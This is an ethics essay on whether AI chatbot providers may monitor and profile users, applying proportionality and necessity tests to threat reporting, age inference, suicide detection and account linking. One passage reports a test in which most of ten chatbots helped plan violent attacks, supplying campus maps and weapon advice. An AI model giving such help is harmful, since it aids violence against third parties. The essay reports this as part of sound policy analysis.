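An audit can establish whether a provider keeps its promises about monitoring, but not whether it should monitor people in the first place. Defenders of monitoring usually answer that question by describing the harm they want to prevent. Their full argument for profiling has five premises:

1. The harm is serious.
2. Profiling users reduces it.
3. No less intrusive measure would reduce it as much.
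4. The benefit outweighs the cost to everyone the provider profiles.
5. The provider is a proper body to do the profiling and act on the results.

If any premise is false, the argument fails. Public debate tends to focus on how serious the harm is, which is the easiest part to prove.

### Proportionality

*Proportionality* is the test of whether a measure works, is the least intrusive one that would work, and does enough good to justify its effect on people's rights. The test covers premises 2 to 4, and the result also depends on how serious the harm is that the measure is meant to prevent.

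In 2008, the council in Poole, England, suspected a family of lying about its address to get into a popular school. Officials followed the family for two weeks and noted which lights were on in the house. Macnish (2015) points out in *An Eye for an Eye* that the same surveillance would almost certainly have been proportionate if the council had reasonably suspected a major terrorist attack.

Macnish treats necessity as a requirement separate from proportionality. Killing an attacker might be proportionate to the threat, but it would be unnecessary if he were so superstitious that he would stop when his victim said "abracadabra" three times. Defences of monitoring often show that a life matters more than a private chat without showing that reading the chat was necessary to save the life.

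Philosophers disagree about how large the benefit must be. Macnish argues that it must exceed the harm by a significant margin. Thomsen (2019), in *The teleological account of proportional surveillance*, first sets out a test in which the benefit only has to equal the harm, then argues that necessity is the only condition we need. This has some merit, because if "no monitoring" is among the options, the best option can't do more harm than good. But a company improving its monitoring will mostly compare one version with another, so it helps to ask separately whether the whole system is worth having.

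Macnish also borrows a limit from Thomas Hurka, who argues that only benefits that are part of the reason for fighting a war count in its favour. The Second World War helped the American economy recover from the Depression, but that recovery did not help to justify the war. By the same reasoning, a provider can't defend safety monitoring by pointing to better products or more accurate advertising.

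The last step of contextual integrity is a similar test, weighing a breach of norms against the purposes of the setting and wider values. The two tests work best together. Proportionality requires checking whether a milder measure would do, which isn't a separate step in Nissenbaum's procedure. Under contextual integrity, damage to the setting counts as a harm even if nobody can show a personal injury. For example, if people stop telling chatbots about their troubles, they lose useful help, even those whom no classifier would ever have flagged.

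### Does profiling reduce serious harm?

OpenAI introduces its account of monitoring with mass shootings, bombing attempts and threats against public officials. But "safety" also covers milder harms, such as a teenager reading a gory story, and a provider has to justify each profile by the harm that profile targets. An article in E-International Relations adds that the stated reason for surveillance must be the real one.

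The case of the Florida man who threatened his ex-girlfriend is the best evidence that profiling can prevent serious harm. According to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), he told ChatGPT that he would wait for her in the car park of a sports centre, and shoot her and then himself if she rejected him. He claimed to have bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, though his lawyer later said he owned no guns. He pleaded guilty. Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the threat, but few people would have wanted OpenAI to delay reporting him to find out.

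Tumbler Ridge is weaker evidence than it first seems. Diab, a Canadian law professor, points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that police had made several mental-health calls to the attacker's home and had seized guns there, which their lawful owner petitioned to get back. Doctors had also hospitalised the attacker involuntarily more than once. A report from OpenAI would have been one more warning to people who already had several. The report could still have mattered, because chats about gun violence might have changed how the police saw the guns.

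Reports also help only if somebody has time to act on them. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing messages. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warns in The New York Times' *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) that more reports might overwhelm the police too. If a classifier produces more flags than people can assess, users lose just as much privacy but get only part of the benefit.

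### Would something milder work?

Christakis gives the main argument for letting providers see conversations, which is that they otherwise cannot step in to prevent harm. A provider does need to see a conversation to warn a victim, but a chatbot can refuse to help an attacker without profiling anyone.

In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published a test in which researchers asked ten chatbots to help plan violent attacks. According to The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids*, the chatbots supported violence in an average of 80% of the 720 responses, with details such as campus maps and advice on choosing weapons. Only Claude refused substantially.

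Companies have changed their models since then, and OpenAI has tightened its limits on weapons questions. But a provider whose chatbot gives campus maps to would-be attackers still has less intrusive measures available than profiling. It should fix the chatbot's answers before claiming it needs to know more about the people asking.

### What do harmless users lose?

Mass scanning may reduce privacy less than it seems to. Register and colleagues distinguish *weak access*, in which a system acquires personal information, from *strong access*, in which someone perceives or understands it. They note Macnish's later argument that only strong access is a matter of privacy. On that view, a classifier could score a billion messages without reducing anyone's privacy, as long as nobody read them.

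Even if that is right, privacy is only one of the things at stake. Register and colleagues point out that an algorithm can use personal information to deny someone a job or a mortgage with no human involved. Macnish's own list of twelve surveillance harms, which Thomsen reproduces, also includes chilling effects, discrimination, loss of trust and abuse of power.

Harmless users can also object that profiling is unfair. In the ethics of self-defence, people who create an unjust threat lose some of their protection against harm, but almost nobody a provider profiles has created one. The provider finds suspects by scanning everyone, so it can't call the scanning of innocent people a side effect, as a detective might after overhearing a suspect's dinner guests.

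The benefit therefore has to be larger than it would be for monitoring someone already under suspicion. A quick scan that leaves no record could meet that standard when the aim is to prevent a grave harm, because it intrudes so little on each person, but a lasting profile would need much stronger justification.

### Should the company be the judge?

A provider may be the only one that knows about a threat. The article in E-International Relations argues that limiting surveillance to official authorities would be too restrictive, because it would also stop citizens from monitoring the powerful.

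The provider decides what counts as dangerous, how much data it needs and whether it made a mistake, and it benefits from those decisions. Monitoring gives it more data, and fear of lawsuits gives it a reason to report too much. Techdirt (2025) argued after the Raine lawsuit that demands for liability can backfire by leading to surveillance.

Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic voluntarily reported two Claude conversations to police within six weeks, with no published threshold for either. In one, a user in San Francisco had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Any employer would report a death threat against an executive, but without a published rule, users can't tell whether Anthropic would also report a threat against a stranger.

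The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, says AI companies should require a warrant before giving the authorities access to data. The People-First Chatbot Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 9 July 2026, would make this a legal requirement for chat logs, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that helped write the model bill it is based on. OpenAI (2026) requires valid legal process when a government asks for data, except in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury.

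A warrant works well when police already suspect someone, but it can't easily govern a provider's referral, because no officer can ask a judge for a conversation that only the provider knows about. EPIC's summary of the bill mentions no emergency exception. Without one, OpenAI might have been unable to send the FBI the Florida man's messages.

The provider could instead give the police only a name and a summary of the threat, and require a warrant for the rest. Even this would need an emergency exception under current US law. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) argues that prompts and replies are "contents" under the Stored Communications Act, and the definition it quotes extends to information about what a message means. Warrants can also be very broad. Christakis describes the prospect of *reverse-prompt warrants*, which would require a company to identify everyone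 who entered a particular prompt.

Another proposal would put an independent body between the provider and the police. Marple, who runs the AI-risk nonprofit Maiden Labs, told The New York Times that chatbot companies should have to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do. Zadig, Yahoo's security chief, objected on constitutional grounds that such a duty could turn companies into government agents.

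Diab considers having trained threat assessors receive the reports and decide which to pass on. That would reduce over-reporting, but Diab objects that the assessors would still have only fragments of text and that providers would still have to scan everyone. Diab prefers voluntary standards that governments negotiate with companies, though these would leave the decision to the company. An independent assessor seems better for cases that can wait a day, especially if the provider withheld the user's name until the assessor found the threat credible.

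Public reporting is the easiest of these reforms. A framework in the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* would require providers to publish and follow a policy on violent threats, but would not give them a general duty to monitor. It would limit referrals to the government to credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence that a human has reviewed. A company could still write a policy too vague to break, so the public would also need figures on the outcomes of its referrals.

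### Can a provider avoid the balance?

Consent is one justification that could make this weighing unnecessary. Macnish defines surveillance as monitoring competent adults without their consent, so the test would not apply to users who had really consented. However, accepting a provider's terms of service rarely amounts to real consent.

Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* recommends that companies get explicit, specific and revocable consent for any non-essential use of data, and ask again when they expand their use of data or change how they evaluate users. Under that rule, OpenAI might have had to ask users before using its age label to limit answers about weapons. But consent can't justify every use, because a fraudster would revoke it and people like Daniel, whom others write about, never gave it.

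Protecting children is another justification. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) defended OpenAI's decision to put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. He acknowledged that asking for ID was a "privacy compromise for adults" but called it a "worthy tradeoff".

Most people accept more paternalism towards a 14-year-old than towards an adult. But if OpenAI put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy in every case, it would let parents read every chat. It doesn't, so it must still be balancing the two. A rule about teenagers also doesn't settle what OpenAI may do to adults to work out which users are teenagers. Altman defended the loss of privacy from ID checks for adults, but did not discuss the loss from analysing how they use ChatGPT.

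EFF opposes age-gating mandates because they threaten every internet user's ability to find information without being tracked. Age inference only partly addresses this objection, because it replaces most ID checks with tracking.

Preventing harm to other people is a better reason to override someone's privacy. A person planning a murder has little basis for objecting that the plan was confidential. However, this mostly justifies what a provider does once it has good evidence about a particular user. It gives much less guidance on how closely the provider may examine everyone else to get that evidence.

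Very large harms raise a different problem, because even a tiny chance of preventing one can seem to justify almost anything. Suppose an engineered pandemic would kill 10 million people, and monitoring reduces the chance of one each year by one in 100,000. Monitoring then saves an average of 100 lives a year. If the reduction is one in 100 million, it saves an average of a tenth of a life a year. Nobody can measure which estimate is right, so whoever chooses the estimate largely decides whether monitoring seems justified.

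*An Unexceptional Theory of Morally Proportional Surveillance in Exceptional Circumstances* argues that emergencies need no special moral rule, because they differ from ordinary cases only in how much good and bad is at stake. That seems right. A possible pandemic is a very strong reason to check requests about dangerous viruses, but we still need to ask whether the check works and whether a less intrusive one would be enough. Altman's exceptions to privacy include "societal-scale harm", such as a massive cybersecurity incident. As that category widens, OpenAI should have to give more evidence to justify using it.

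### When the user is the person in danger

When a user threatens someone else, the user's privacy has to be weighed against another person's safety, but when a user writes about suicide, monitoring exposes the same person it might protect. Monitoring defeats its purpose if fear of being reported stops her from writing.

Acting without her agreement may be justified because a suicidal crisis can distort someone's judgement, and she may later be glad somebody intervened. But most adults who write about suicide can still make decisions, and a visit from strangers may frighten them more than it helps. Alerting a trusted contact whom she chose in advance takes both concerns into account.

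Several US states now require chatbot operators to detect suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* warns that the legal definitions are uncertain and that software has trouble detecting passive suicidal thoughts, such as a wish not to wake up. A cautious operator may therefore flag anything that sounds sad. This does little harm if it only leads to a gentle question, but a lot if it leads to a call to the police.

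Adults have a duty to look after teenagers, so OpenAI's plan to contact a suicidal teenager's parents, or the authorities in an emergency, is easier to justify than the same steps for an adult. But the plan also makes errors in age inference more harmful, because a suicidal adult whom the model misclassifies as 17 could lose the right to decide who learns about their suicidal thoughts.

### Four cases

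The same premises give different answers in different cases.

| Case | Premise that carries it furthest | Premise that defeats or limits it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring every adult's age | The harm to children is serious | No milder measure would do as much | A stopgap at best |
| Reporting an ambiguous threat to police | The harm is serious | The benefit outweighs the cost | Not justified without better evidence |
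| Linking accounts to stop weapons misuse | No milder measure would do as much | The benefit outweighs the cost, if the links are weak | Justified after a specific sign of misuse |
| Giving an insurer a distress flag | The harm is serious | All the others | Not justified |

The few public figures on the accuracy of age inference are discouraging, and settings or age signals on a child's device would reveal much less about everyone else. Those alternatives aren't available everywhere yet, so a provider can reasonably say that it needs something in the meantime. If it uses age inference, it should rely on as few signals as possible and stop once a good device signal is available.

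**Ambiguous threats.** On 3 April 2026, France's RAID police unit arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill a CIA, Mossad or French intelligence agent. According to Particle News, the FBI had alerted the French authorities. Police found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems and went from custody to involuntary hospital treatment.

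It is hard to say whether the report did more good than harm. He may have needed treatment, but an armed arrest is a terrible way to get it. The general problem is easier to see as a calculation. Let p be the chance that a user is planning an attack, q the chance that a report would stop it, B the harm of the attack, and C the harm of a mistaken police visit. A report does more good than harm if

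p × q × B > (1 − p) × C

Suppose an attack is 100 times as bad as a mistaken visit. If reports always stopped attacks, it would be right to report anyone with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If reports stopped one attack in ten, the threshold would be about 9%. In the earlier example, 8% of violence flags were correct after review, so the decision would depend on q, the chance that a report stops an attack, which nobody has measured. The calculation also leaves out everyone who stops confiding in the chatbot. Since the provider is breaking the norm, it should have to supply the missing evidence, and until then it should investigate ambiguous threats further before calling the police.

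**Account linking.** Banning one account does little to stop someone who has 28 others, so linking accounts is often necessary. OpenAI reports that people who misuse AI seldom stay on one platform and sometimes use several companies' models, which limits what any single provider can achieve. Even so, delaying a weapons project may be very valuable. The loss of privacy for other users is acceptable as long as the search starts from a specific sign of misuse and relies on strong evidence that the accounts are linked.

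No AI provider is known to share self-harm flags with health insurers, but suppose an insurer asks for the names of customers whose chats a classifier has flagged. It says it wants to offer them counselling early. Under Hurka's limit, any money the insurer would save doesn't count as a benefit, because cutting its costs was never the reason for scanning the chats. Counselling does count, but the chatbot can suggest it without telling the insurer anything. The insurer is also a bad recipient for the flag because it profits from avoiding expensive customers.

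Asking for consent would not justify the insurer's plan. If the insurer offered a discount to customers who shared their flags, people with nothing to hide would accept first. The insurer could then guess why the others had refused.
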